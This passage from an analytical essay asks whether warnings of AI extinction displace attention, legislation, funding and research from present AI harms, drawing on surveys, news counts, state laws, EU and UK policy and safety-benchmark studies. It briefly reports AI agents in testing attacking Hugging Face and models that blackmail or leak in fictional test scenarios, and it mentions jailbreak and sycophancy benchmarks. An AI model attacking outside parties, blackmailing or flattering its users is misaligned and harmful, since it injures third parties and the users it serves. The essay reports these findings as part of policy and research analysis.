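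Such losses may not last. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Americans' sharing of climate links on Facebook fell by 80% in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, and then fell again.

In *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, Beiser-McGrath (2022) disputes that worry held steady, comparing the same Britons' answers in November 2019 and June 2020. They moved about a quarter of a point towards the economy on an 11-point scale between prioritising the economy and prioritising the environment. The share who named climate change or the environment as the country's most important issue fell by about one percentage point.

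His second survey was done in the same country and month as the one by Evensen and colleagues. The most likely reason for the different results is that he asked people to choose between issues. Someone who loses a job can think climate change is as serious as ever and still put the economy first. The effect he found was still small, but it is closer to what critics of AI warnings fear, because legislators and donors also have to choose. Hoes and Gilardi's ratings are like the questions that showed almost no change.

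What people write online does not always match what they say in surveys. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* examined Twitter from 2019 to 2021 and found that on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, people tweeted less about climate change, and their climate tweets expressed less fear and anger. A larger analysis of nearly 24 million tweets, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), also found less fear and anxiety in climate tweets when the virus surged. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. These findings could mean that worry is finite after all, or that the most anxious people were tweeting about the virus instead.

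### When one worry raises another

There is also good reason to expect warnings of catastrophe to increase concern about present harms. In an early experiment, people who read a short newspaper report of a tragic event gave higher estimates of how common many different dangers were. A report of a fatal stabbing raised estimates for natural hazards as much as for homicide, and a happy story lowered estimates for all the dangers. Psychologists call this affect generalization, because the bad mood created by one danger affects how people judge others.

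If mood explains why Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines raised the capability rating for immediate risks, the headlines should have made earthquakes seem more likely too. Another explanation is that people learn something about the technology from the headlines. A reader who hears that AI companies can't reliably control their agents has reason to trust those companies less with medical records. The extra worry should then be limited to AI, and it may outlast the mood. Either explanation makes d negative, but only the second would be much help to people who campaign specifically against AI's present harms.

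*Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2026) suggests that related subjects gain attention together. The study followed Bluesky users before and after war broke out between Iran, the United States and Israel on 28 February 2026, using 645.5 million reposts and a language model that sorted the posts by subject. Interest in the new war tended to rise together with interest in the Israel–Palestine conflict, which involves some of the same countries. Other subjects, both political and non-political, more consistently lost part of their share of attention.

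The war in Ukraine fell in between. Nearly half of the users who had mostly reposted about Ukraine switched to posting mostly about Iran, though some later switched back. Many people who had shown little interest in any of these wars also began to repost about the new one. Interest in a new war can grow in this way without drawing people away from an older one.

Kalashi and colleagues cite pandemic research by Sisco and colleagues, who found that when people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change and terrorism but more to unemployment and the economy, which the virus directly affected. Warnings of extinction by AI may likewise draw attention to autonomous weapons or hacking and away from less closely connected subjects, such as wrongful arrests. The subjects that lose the most attention might be unrelated to AI. Richards and colleagues worried that AI extinction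 would also distract people from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The evidence on unrelated subjects fits that worry better than it fits the claim that warnings about AI hurt other campaigns about AI.

### What newspapers print

Extinction did not dominate news about AI's dangers before the recent dispute. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 31,252 English-language articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify the negative effects described in each article and sort them into seven categories. This produced 36,793 effects from 12,385 articles, and one article could count in several categories.

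| Category of risk | Share of US articles | Range across the six countries |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3% | 25.1–44.6% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 31.1–38.6% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 15.5–25.9% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 15.4–21.9% |

The category that includes extinction, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", accounted for 20.0% of American articles and 21.4% of Israeli ones, the two highest shares. These figures overstate the coverage of catastrophe because the category also includes ordinary unreliability. Left-wing American outlets tended to use such stories to complain about crude safeguards that users could easily break, while right-wing ones wrote about AI annihilating humanity. Discrimination appeared in 36.1% of right-wing outlets' articles and 24.9% of left-wing outlets' articles, though the right-wing examples included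 chatbots biased against conservatives.

These figures make it hard to claim that coverage of extinction risk had crowded present harms out of the news by late 2024. But they don't measure how much warnings reduce coverage of present harms, because Allaham and colleagues compared countries and outlets, not the weeks before and after a warning. The researchers could also download only 17.5% of the articles they wanted. Many of the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared, and newspapers with paying readers may cover AI differently.

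Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 is a good occasion for the missing comparison, because it was sudden and very widely read. The comparison should use the number of stories about present harms as well as their share of coverage, since the share can fall while the number rises. Suppose a newspaper ran 100 articles on AI in the month before, of which 10 were about extinction and 40 about present harms. In the month after, it ran 200, of which 80 were about extinction and 60 about present harms. Articles about present harms rose by 20 and articles about extinction by 70, so d was about −0.3, although a critic could call it displacement because the share about present harms fell from 40% to 30%. If the newspaper had instead kept to 100 articles on AI, and the 70 extra stories about extinction had replaced 30 about present harms and 40 on other AI topics, d would have been about +0.4.

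## Where laws, money and researchers have gone

Laws and spending are a stricter test of the diversion claim than survey ratings because they involve real choices. The record supports the claim only if work on present harms fell, or grew more slowly than it otherwise would have, because work on catastrophe grew.

Comparing yearly totals can hide displacement or suggest it where there was none. Suppose a legislature passed 40 laws on present harms last year and would have passed 50 this year, but spent so long on two laws about extinction that it passed only 46. Laws on present harms rose by six, but the displacement rate is 2 because the two extinction laws displaced four others. A government that dislikes one kind of regulation might also cut it just as another kind happens to grow. It helps to check whether present harms lost laws, money or researchers in the same places where catastrophe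 gained them, and what else changed at the time.

### State laws by subject

American states have passed hundreds of AI laws while Congress has passed very few, so they provide the most detailed record. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, published by a company that sells legislative tracking, divides the 144 state AI laws of 2025 into four groups:

- 67 mainly restrict deepfakes.
- 28 place duties on companies that develop or use AI.
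- 27 require nothing of anyone, and do things like set up a study group.
- 22 apply only to the government's own use of AI.

Two of the 144 laws, in California and New York, deal with the dangers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems. Even without those two, states passed 43 more AI laws than in 2024, when they passed 99.

The bills legislators introduced were similarly varied. *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (Public Utility Center, University of Florida, 2026) gives a preliminary count for 2025, in which the most common themes were public-sector use of AI (223 bills), consumer protection (113), transparency (91), child safety (72), and biometrics and deepfakes (64). New York's legislators introduced the most bills on each of the first three themes and passed a frontier law the same year.

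*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, has the best count by subject for 2026 and compares the two years.

| Subject | 2025 | 2026, to 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| All AI laws | 121 by 1 July, 159 by the end of the year | 109 |
| Data centres (counted separately) | 27 by 1 July, 37 by the end of the year | 28 |
| Companion chatbots | 2 states | 14 laws |
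| Frontier safety frameworks | 2 states | 1 bill passed, in Illinois |

State lawmakers were most active in 2026 on chatbots that act as friends or partners, and most of the new chatbot laws require operators to address self-harm and sexual content involving minors. States also passed at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI. Only Illinois joined California and New York in requiring frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks.

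The total on 1 July was 12 lower than a year earlier, and 29 states had passed an AI law, compared with 39 a year before. One frontier bill in Illinois can't explain the drop. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular sessions in even-numbered years. President Trump also signed an order in December 2025 setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatening to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

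A critic could point out that growth in state AI bills has slowed. MultiState counted fewer than 200 in 2023, 634 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, gives more than 1,500 for 2026. The number therefore rose by about a quarter in 2026, after nearly doubling in 2025. However, shorter sessions and federal threats would also slow growth, and the number of bills can't keep doubling when legislators in almost every state already work on AI.

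These totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI law. For 2025, Brennen's centre found 159 and MultiState 144. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for laws protecting children from AI, counted 84 for the first half of 2026 (*84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety*, 2026). A difference between two organisations' figures is therefore not evidence of a trend.

Counting laws also gives a law that sets up a study group the same weight as one that creates a criminal offence. A single frontier law might take more of a legislature's time than ten laws on deepfakes. But the strictest new penalties aren't in the frontier laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Engine reports that Tennessee made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to do things like provide emotional support,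 and that Oregon let individuals sue under its chatbot law. Engine opposes both measures, so it has reason to make them sound harsh.

### Why broad discrimination laws failed

One important kind of protection against present harms collapsed while frontier laws advanced. In 2024 Colorado passed the first general state AI law, which required risk management, impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems such as hiring software. *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, found that legislators in other states introduced dozens of broad bills against algorithmic discrimination in 2025 and that all of them failed. In May 2026, before Colorado's law had taken effect, the state replaced it with one built around notice and disclosure. Brennen describes the result as the "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic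 discrimination.

The timing fits the diversion claim, but the pattern across states does not. Colorado has no frontier law that could have displaced its discrimination law. Virginia has no frontier law either, and its governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in 2025. New York and California both have frontier laws, and New York's Senate also passed a Colorado-style bill with independent audits in 2026. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed a law on 30 September 2026 that stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

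Colorado's legislators had other reasons to retreat. Governor Jared Polis worried about the 2024 law's effect on innovation even as he signed it, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). A lawsuit then challenged the law's constitutionality, the US Department of Justice joined the suit, and a court paused enforcement.

Federal policy may explain why the two kinds of law moved in opposite directions. Brennen and colleagues think states gave up on discrimination bills partly because the Trump administration opposed diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. They also think the administration's attempt to stop states from enforcing AI laws prompted several Democratic states to write strong ones, including New York's frontier law. If they are right, the totals would look like displacement even if neither subject had displaced the other.

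It is also possible that legislators turned to frontier bills because discrimination bills had become hopeless. In that case, the decline of discrimination bills helped frontier bills to grow, the reverse of what the critics claim.

Companies' preferences may also matter. OpenAI opposed earlier frontier bills but endorsed the one in Illinois, while California's chamber of commerce led the opposition to the bill on automated dismissals. Frontier laws apply to a handful of very rich developers, whereas a law on hiring or dismissal has many more opponents because it applies to nearly every large employer. Laws on catastrophe could therefore be easier to pass even if no one has lost interest in discrimination.

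### Congress and the autumn of 2026

Congress has done less than the states, and one of the few AI-related laws it has passed addresses a present harm. Since May 2026 the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours.

A catastrophe law could still weaken protections against present harms if Congress used it to override state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create national rules for frontier models and block certain state laws on AI development for three years. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) finds that the draft would leave much existing state law intact. But a later version could cancel dozens of protections if it traded away the states' chatbot and employment laws in return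 for frontier rules.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September set off the latest argument about extinction, but it has so far been a poor test of how legislators respond. California's legislature had ended its session eight days earlier. Governor Newsom signed three child-safety bills two days after the resignation, but signing bills that have already passed takes little time. In late October, New York's governor signed a law against unsafe chatbot behaviour with children. By then eight states had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. None of this suggests that officials stopped addressing present harms, but there will be better evidence when most state legislatures reconvene in 2027.

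Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and have promised investigations that cover data centres and surveillance as well as AI companies. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. That rivalry could limit how far concern about catastrophe displaces other issues, since the labour and judiciary committees would keep their own AI work whatever another committee did about superintelligence.

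### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act covers both catastrophic risks and more immediate harms. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most powerful models must also look for and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control and help with making biological weapons. Separate requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, lending and policing, include risk management, record keeping and human oversight.

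The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including through fines, on 2 August 2026. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start the same day. But in the spring, Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) noted, EU negotiators reached political agreement on a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the package had entered into force and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. People unfairly rejected by hiring software must therefore wait 16 months longer for the law's protection, while the powers most relevant to catastrophic risk took effect on schedule.

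This is the strongest legislative evidence for the diversion claim, because the same institutions advanced one set of rules and held back the other. Whether this was diversion depends on their reasons.

When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that technical standards weren't ready. Companies use these standards to show that they comply, and the European standards bodies had fallen behind schedule. The Commission also wanted to reduce the burden of regulation on European business, which companies had lobbied for. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act.

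Their letter also asked for a pause in the rules for general-purpose models, so industry pressure can't by itself explain why the Commission proposed delaying only the high-risk duties. Fear of catastrophe might have protected the other rules, but there are more ordinary explanations. The duties for general-purpose models had already applied for three months when the Commission made its proposal, and only enforcement was still to come. The code of practice they relied on was finished, and several of the largest developers had signed it. They also affected few companies, whereas the high-risk duties affected banks, hospitals and employers across the continent.

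Fear of catastrophe could have helped to save one set of rules without delaying the other. To show that it caused the delay, critics would need evidence that officials would have finished the high-risk rules on time if they hadn't been working on powerful models. That work would most plausibly have caused delay by occupying the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office has limited staff, and the Commission missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which uses count as high-risk. However, outside bodies were responsible for the missing standards, and they didn't write the code of practice. Late standards and pressure from business therefore explain the postponement much better than concern about catastrophe does.

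The amendments weakened some protections against present harms, but they also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, a year before the first high-risk duties. As in the American states, legislators were more willing to ban a particular abuse than to make thousands of companies check their software for discrimination.

### Two institutes change their names

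The British government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and promised that the institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to the complete loss of human control. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

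Here a single organisation with a limited budget stopped working on a present harm and kept working on catastrophe, which is what the critics fear. But its new remit also included fraud and child sexual abuse, and the institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The government's change was more a shift from fairness towards security than from present harms towards future ones.

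The government seems to have been motivated more by growth and diplomacy than by new alarm about extinction. It presented the change as part of its plan for economic growth, three days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. Victims of discrimination probably lost less than the announcement suggests, because the institute was a research body that could not punish anyone. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office kept their powers over discrimination and personal data.

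In the United States, the Trump administration weakened federal policy on both AI safety and fairness in 2025. When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January, he ended its reporting duties for powerful models and its measures against discrimination. In March, Wired reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the US AI Safety Institute, had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's research partners and had asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

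The administration cut terms used in both fairness work and catastrophe work at NIST, in line with its innovation-first view. If catastrophe work had displaced fairness work there, it should have gained when fairness work lost.

Catastrophe work has recovered more than fairness work. The renamed centre kept the job of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. By July 2026, according to Brennen, the administration had restricted or delayed the release of some of the most advanced models on national-security grounds. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. A critic can fairly say that national-security concerns protected catastrophe work but not fairness work. But this administration would probably have cut fairness work even if nobody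 had worried about extinction.

### Grants and investment

Most of the available figures on funding come from organisations with a reason to make one side look rich or poor.

| Money | Amount | Period | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety research | $336 million | Several years | Loi and colleagues, who criticise this funding |
| Ten American philanthropies, for present harms | More than $200 million | No timetable | The funders, in November 2023 |
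| Humanity AI, a coalition of ten philanthropies | $500 million | Five years | The coalition, in October 2025 |
| Private investment in generative AI | $33.9 billion | 2024 alone | Stanford's AI Index |

Loi and colleagues cite the first figure as evidence that people who emphasise the far future receive "outsized resources". They give no total for work on present harms to compare it with, so the figure doesn't show that the resources are outsized. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest charitable funder of research on AI catastrophe.

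Humanity AI includes the MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla foundations and the Omidyar Network. It aims to give people outside the technology industry a say in AI's effects on work, education, culture and democracy. Its $500 million amounts to $100 million a year. Not all of that is for the harms critics usually list, and the foundations might have spent part of it on similar work anyway. Still, the announcement came after two years of prominent warnings about extinction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that those warnings had cut off philanthropic money for everything else. Grant data that Erich Grunewald collected in 2023 suggested the same over a shorter period.

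Open Philanthropy's other large programmes include global health and farm animal welfare, so money that it moves into AI safety may come from those programmes rather than from research on facial recognition. The Ford and MacArthur foundations have long supported civil rights and social justice, and would be unlikely to fund alignment research if they stopped funding AI ethics. Because the two sets of donors overlap so little, funding either field probably takes little money from the other.

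The diversion of money may be greater within a single programme. Loi and colleagues object that research on existential risk takes up a substantial share of alignment funding, leaving less for immediate dangers such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions. A donor with a fixed budget for making AI systems behave well has to choose between these projects. But Loi and colleagues don't break the funding down, and a method that stops a chatbot from manipulating people might help with both kinds of danger.

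Money meant to prevent AI catastrophe could also affect legislation without paying for research. Loi and colleagues report that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This is a real channel of influence, though Congress still hasn't passed a law on frontier models.

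People in the field complain that too little money goes to advocacy. Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI safety work for the research group Rethink Priorities, argues that funders favour research instead. He relays rough estimates that work to get safety policies adopted receives less than 10% as much money as research, and that governance researchers outnumber advocates three to one. Dickens wants more money for advocacy, so he too is an interested party, and he admits that he hasn't seriously tried to estimate the totals. If he is roughly right, catastrophe funding competes for scientists much more than for legislators' time.

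Both kinds of philanthropy are small compared with investment in building AI, so disputes over how to divide charitable grants concern a very small part of the money. The three philanthropic totals in the table add up to a little over $1 billion over several years, about 3% of the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. That figure excludes what the big technology companies spend on their own data centres. Redirecting 1% of the $33.9 billion to research on either kind of harm would have provided $339 million, more than three times Humanity AI's yearly budget.

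### Papers and research teams

Judging by academic publications, little research can have moved from present harms to catastrophe. Of the conference papers that Silva and Oduro classified, 3.1% were about safety and 6.1% were about ethics, and only 28 of the safety papers dealt directly with catastrophe. Even if every one of those had replaced an ethics paper, the loss would be less than 1% of a possible 4,254 ethics papers.

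This count may be too narrow, since people who fear extinction also work on interpretability and alignment training. If all 2,182 safety papers had replaced ethics papers one for one, ethics would have lost about a third of its potential output. But most of the safety researchers would probably have worked on some other part of machine learning rather than on discrimination. If one ethics paper was lost for every ten safety papers, the loss would be about 5%.

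However, the 1% figure is a limit only for academic conferences, because it excludes work posted on forums and unpublished work by companies' safety teams.

Stanford's AI Index for 2025 counted 1,278 papers on responsible AI at leading conferences in 2024, up 29% from 992 the year before. The count combines research on fairness and privacy with research on safety and security, so it doesn't show which of the two grew faster. The conferences were also growing quickly, so the share of papers on responsible AI rose by much less.

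Measuring displacement directly would require following individual researchers. If 100 people entered AI safety and ten of them had previously studied discrimination, the displacement rate for established researchers would be at most about 0.1, and lower if new people filled the jobs they left. Students have no previous specialism, so researchers could ask them which other topics they seriously considered. Nobody appears to have published a large study of this kind, although it would measure the effect on careers better than any count of papers.

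Governments have also cut funding for research on present harms for reasons unrelated to AI catastrophe. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, including those on diversity programmes and misinformation. So a later fall in American papers on these subjects would be weak evidence that researchers had moved to AI safety.

Companies racing to release new models have cut teams working on AI's present harms and teams working on catastrophe. Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which worked on present harms, while hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work on controlling superintelligence and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after both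 of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

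## How to decide which research area gets the next unit of effort

Whether warnings of catastrophe do harm on balance depends on both the displacement rate and how much good the next unit of effort does on each problem. Effective altruists usually estimate the second by multiplying a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness.

### Three ratios

In its precise form, the method defines each factor as a ratio:

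- **Importance** is the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
- **Tractability** is the percentage of the problem that people solve when resources rise by 1%.
- **Neglectedness** is the percentage by which one extra dollar raises the resources already going to the problem.

The units in the middle cancel, which leaves the good done by an extra dollar:

(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

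Suppose a donor has $100,000 to give. Area A is research on keeping AI agents under control, and area B is research on errors in software that decides welfare claims. In this invented example, solving all of A would do five times as much good as solving all of B, but A already receives $200 million a year and B only $10 million.

| Area | Good done per 1% solved | % solved per 1% more resources | % more resources from $100,000 | Good done by $100,000 |
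|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| B, if less tractable | 2 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.08 |

The donor should choose B, although A is more important, because the same gift makes a much bigger difference to a small field. But welfare agencies might refuse to release their records, in which case extra researchers would find few errors. If that lowers B's tractability from 0.2 to 0.04, as in the last row, the donor should choose A. The ranking reverses once B's tractability falls below 0.05, a quarter of the first estimate, and hardly anyone can estimate tractability that precisely.

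This one guess also changes how much diversion it takes for attention to A to do net harm. With the first estimate, a unit of effort is worth four times as much on B as on A, so attention to A does net harm if the displacement rate is above 0.25. With the second, the rate would have to be above 1.25.

The method applies only to the next gift. If B's budget grew to $40 million and its tractability stayed at 0.2, another $100,000 would do no more good in B than in A. An area may also be neglected because experts have found nothing useful to do there, in which case low funding is a sign of low tractability.

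Even the budgets depend on judgement about which spending counts. Suppose three-quarters of A's $200 million pays for making commercial agents follow their customers' instructions, and this does nothing to prevent loss of control. A's relevant budget is then $50 million, and A ties with B.

### Critch's scores

Andrew Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten areas of AI research for people who want to prevent extinction or something comparably bad. He used three criteria:

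- **Helpfulness to existential safety** depends on what people will probably do with the research, including people who don't care about extinction.
- **Educational value** is how much a researcher who does care about extinction would learn by studying the area.
- **Neglect** is how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks is needed. He scored it for 2015 and 2020 and forecast it for 2030.

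Critch calls the scores entirely subjective. He doesn't multiply them or score tractability separately. Educational value is a useful added criterion, because a student might choose a topic for what it teaches and then work on something else.

Critch thought that well-intentioned research could be unhelpful. In 2020, he gave preference learning, which trains AI systems on what people want and includes RLHF, 1/10 for helpfulness and 1/10 for neglect. He expected companies to use such methods mainly to make products that people want and advertisements that they click on. He also thought that progress on alignment in general would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties.

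Research on accountability, which makes it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI systems do, got 8/10 for helpfulness and 7/10 for neglect. Critch compared AI companies with drug companies, which need permission to develop synthetic viruses and must accept outside audits. A government is more likely to impose a duty on AI companies if researchers have already shown that companies can meet it. If the necessary methods are ten years away, a company can call the demand unreasonable.

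For the same reason, he rated fairness research 6/10 for helpfulness, far above preference learning. So a researcher trying to prevent extinction thought work on discrimination would help more than much alignment research.

Companies adopted RLHF, as Critch expected, but that doesn't prove the research made catastrophe more likely. Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF, replied to Critch that alignment research can directly improve safety, because the better developers can control what their systems try to do, the less likely those systems are to do things nobody wants.

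Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how companies decide when to release a product. They were discussing research on robustness (a system's ability to keep working when conditions change), which Critch had likewise rated 1/10 for helpfulness. Critch assumed that companies wait for a roughly fixed level of reliability, so the research leads to an earlier release but not a safer product. Christiano thought companies trade reliability against other qualities. Suppose a company releases a system once its reliability and speed scores add up to 10. Without the research, it might release a system that scores 4 for reliability and 6 for speed. With the research, it might reach 10 earlier, with 6 for reliability and 4 for speed, and the public would get a safer product. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that he could treat it as the only factor.

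Neither model fits the 2026 break-ins well, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Research that makes agents more reliable during testing can prevent such harm regardless of how it affects the release date.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that Critch's own plan needs something close to preference learning. A law might require a system to be fair, but engineers can't train it on the word "fair". They have to work out which behaviour counts as fair, reward it, and make sure the system still behaves that way in new situations.

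Daniel Filan objected to the high score for accountability. Regulation can protect established companies from competitors, or reflect the views of people who know little about what they are regulating, so making demands easier to enforce isn't always good. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands, but thought it valuable that governments had begun to make any.

Shah's objection is the strongest challenge to the low score, because it identifies a use for the research even if we accept Critch's aims. The high score for accountability is easier to defend. Governments have since passed laws on frontier models, but hardly any of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro classified used evidence from audits, so accountability research still looks neglected.

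### Would companies do it anyway?

Critch's neglect scores depend heavily on what companies would do without outside help. He thought companies would never neglect robustness, because they need it to sell AI products, and that advertising would always pay for preference learning. He expected research on preventing harmful side effects to remain neglected, especially where several systems cause the harm together, because courts find it easier to punish harm that has one responsible party.

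An outsider should therefore count only the difference their work makes. Suppose a method for making chatbots admit uncertainty is worth 10 units of good, but companies have an 80% chance of developing it just as soon by themselves. The outsider's expected contribution is 10 × 0.2 = 2 units. A method for finding harm that two companies' agents cause jointly might be worth only 4 units, but if companies have a 10% chance of developing it just as soon, the outsider's expected contribution is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 units.

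A good clue to where the next unit of effort should go is who suffers when the system fails. Customers complain about a chatbot that gives wrong answers, and the company loses money until it fixes the problem. A job applicant whom hiring software unfairly rejects isn't the customer, and neither was Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Companies therefore have too little reason to prevent either harm. Critics call the first a present harm, and people who fear catastrophe cite the second as evidence.

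The test works badly for whole fields. Nisan, a reader of Critch's post, expected companies to do enough alignment research to pass internal reviews and avoid immediate lawsuits, but not enough to prevent a catastrophe. If so, alignment could be crowded overall while its most important part remained neglected. Companies may also keep what they learn secret, so outside work can be useful even when it repeats theirs.

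### Which problems do better models fix?

Some safety problems may shrink simply because AI systems become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for such problems by comparing safety benchmark scores with scores on general ability. They define safetywashing as presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Several of them, including both lead researchers, worked at the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

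The researchers combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model, giving more weight to tests that separated strong models from weak ones. Across 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

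| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts; used in research on supervising superhuman AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resists automated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
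| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked general capability closely. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave the problems those benchmarks measure to the people who make models more capable, and to work on problems that will persist or get worse. On these results, both stereotyping and help with biological weapons deserve attention, so the test doesn't support either side of the dispute over present harms.

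The choice of measure can decide the result. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one with 95% confidence that is right 95% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, also penalises uncertainty. In its simplest form, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, for the second. This makes the second model look much better calibrated when it is only more accurate. In the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with the language models' accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone.

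A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' own summary, pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. A high correlation could therefore reflect past safety research, and ending that research might end the improvement. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't show causation and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding problems that will persist.

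A benchmark can also fail to measure the problem it is named after. Ren and colleagues found that scores on tests of alignment with human preferences rise with capability, but these tests mostly measure whether people like a chatbot's answers, not whether a capable agent would obey an order to stop. The study is therefore better evidence against using certain benchmarks as proof of safety than against whole areas of research.

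The percentages Ren and colleagues reported are now out of date, since the models they tested included Llama 3 and others of that generation. The percentages were also imprecise. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low, but by a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 40% across 26 models is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to almost 70%.

Later work suggests that small samples are a serious problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Across the first nine models, the ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Across 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. Someone who tested only the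 first nine would have concluded that more capable models would largely stop raising false alarms.

Other R-Judge measures did track knowledge closely, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.76, which supports the earlier finding that the result depends on the measure. On the benchmark's main score, a program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models. In a separate test, models with more general knowledge tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and call all their results exploratory.

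*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from *Safetywashing* and compared nine of the benchmarks that didn't simply track capability. Apart from the three jailbreak tests, many correlated only weakly with one another. A model that resists jailbreaks may still be biased or flatter its users, so researchers can't use one of these problems to represent them all.

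### Now or later

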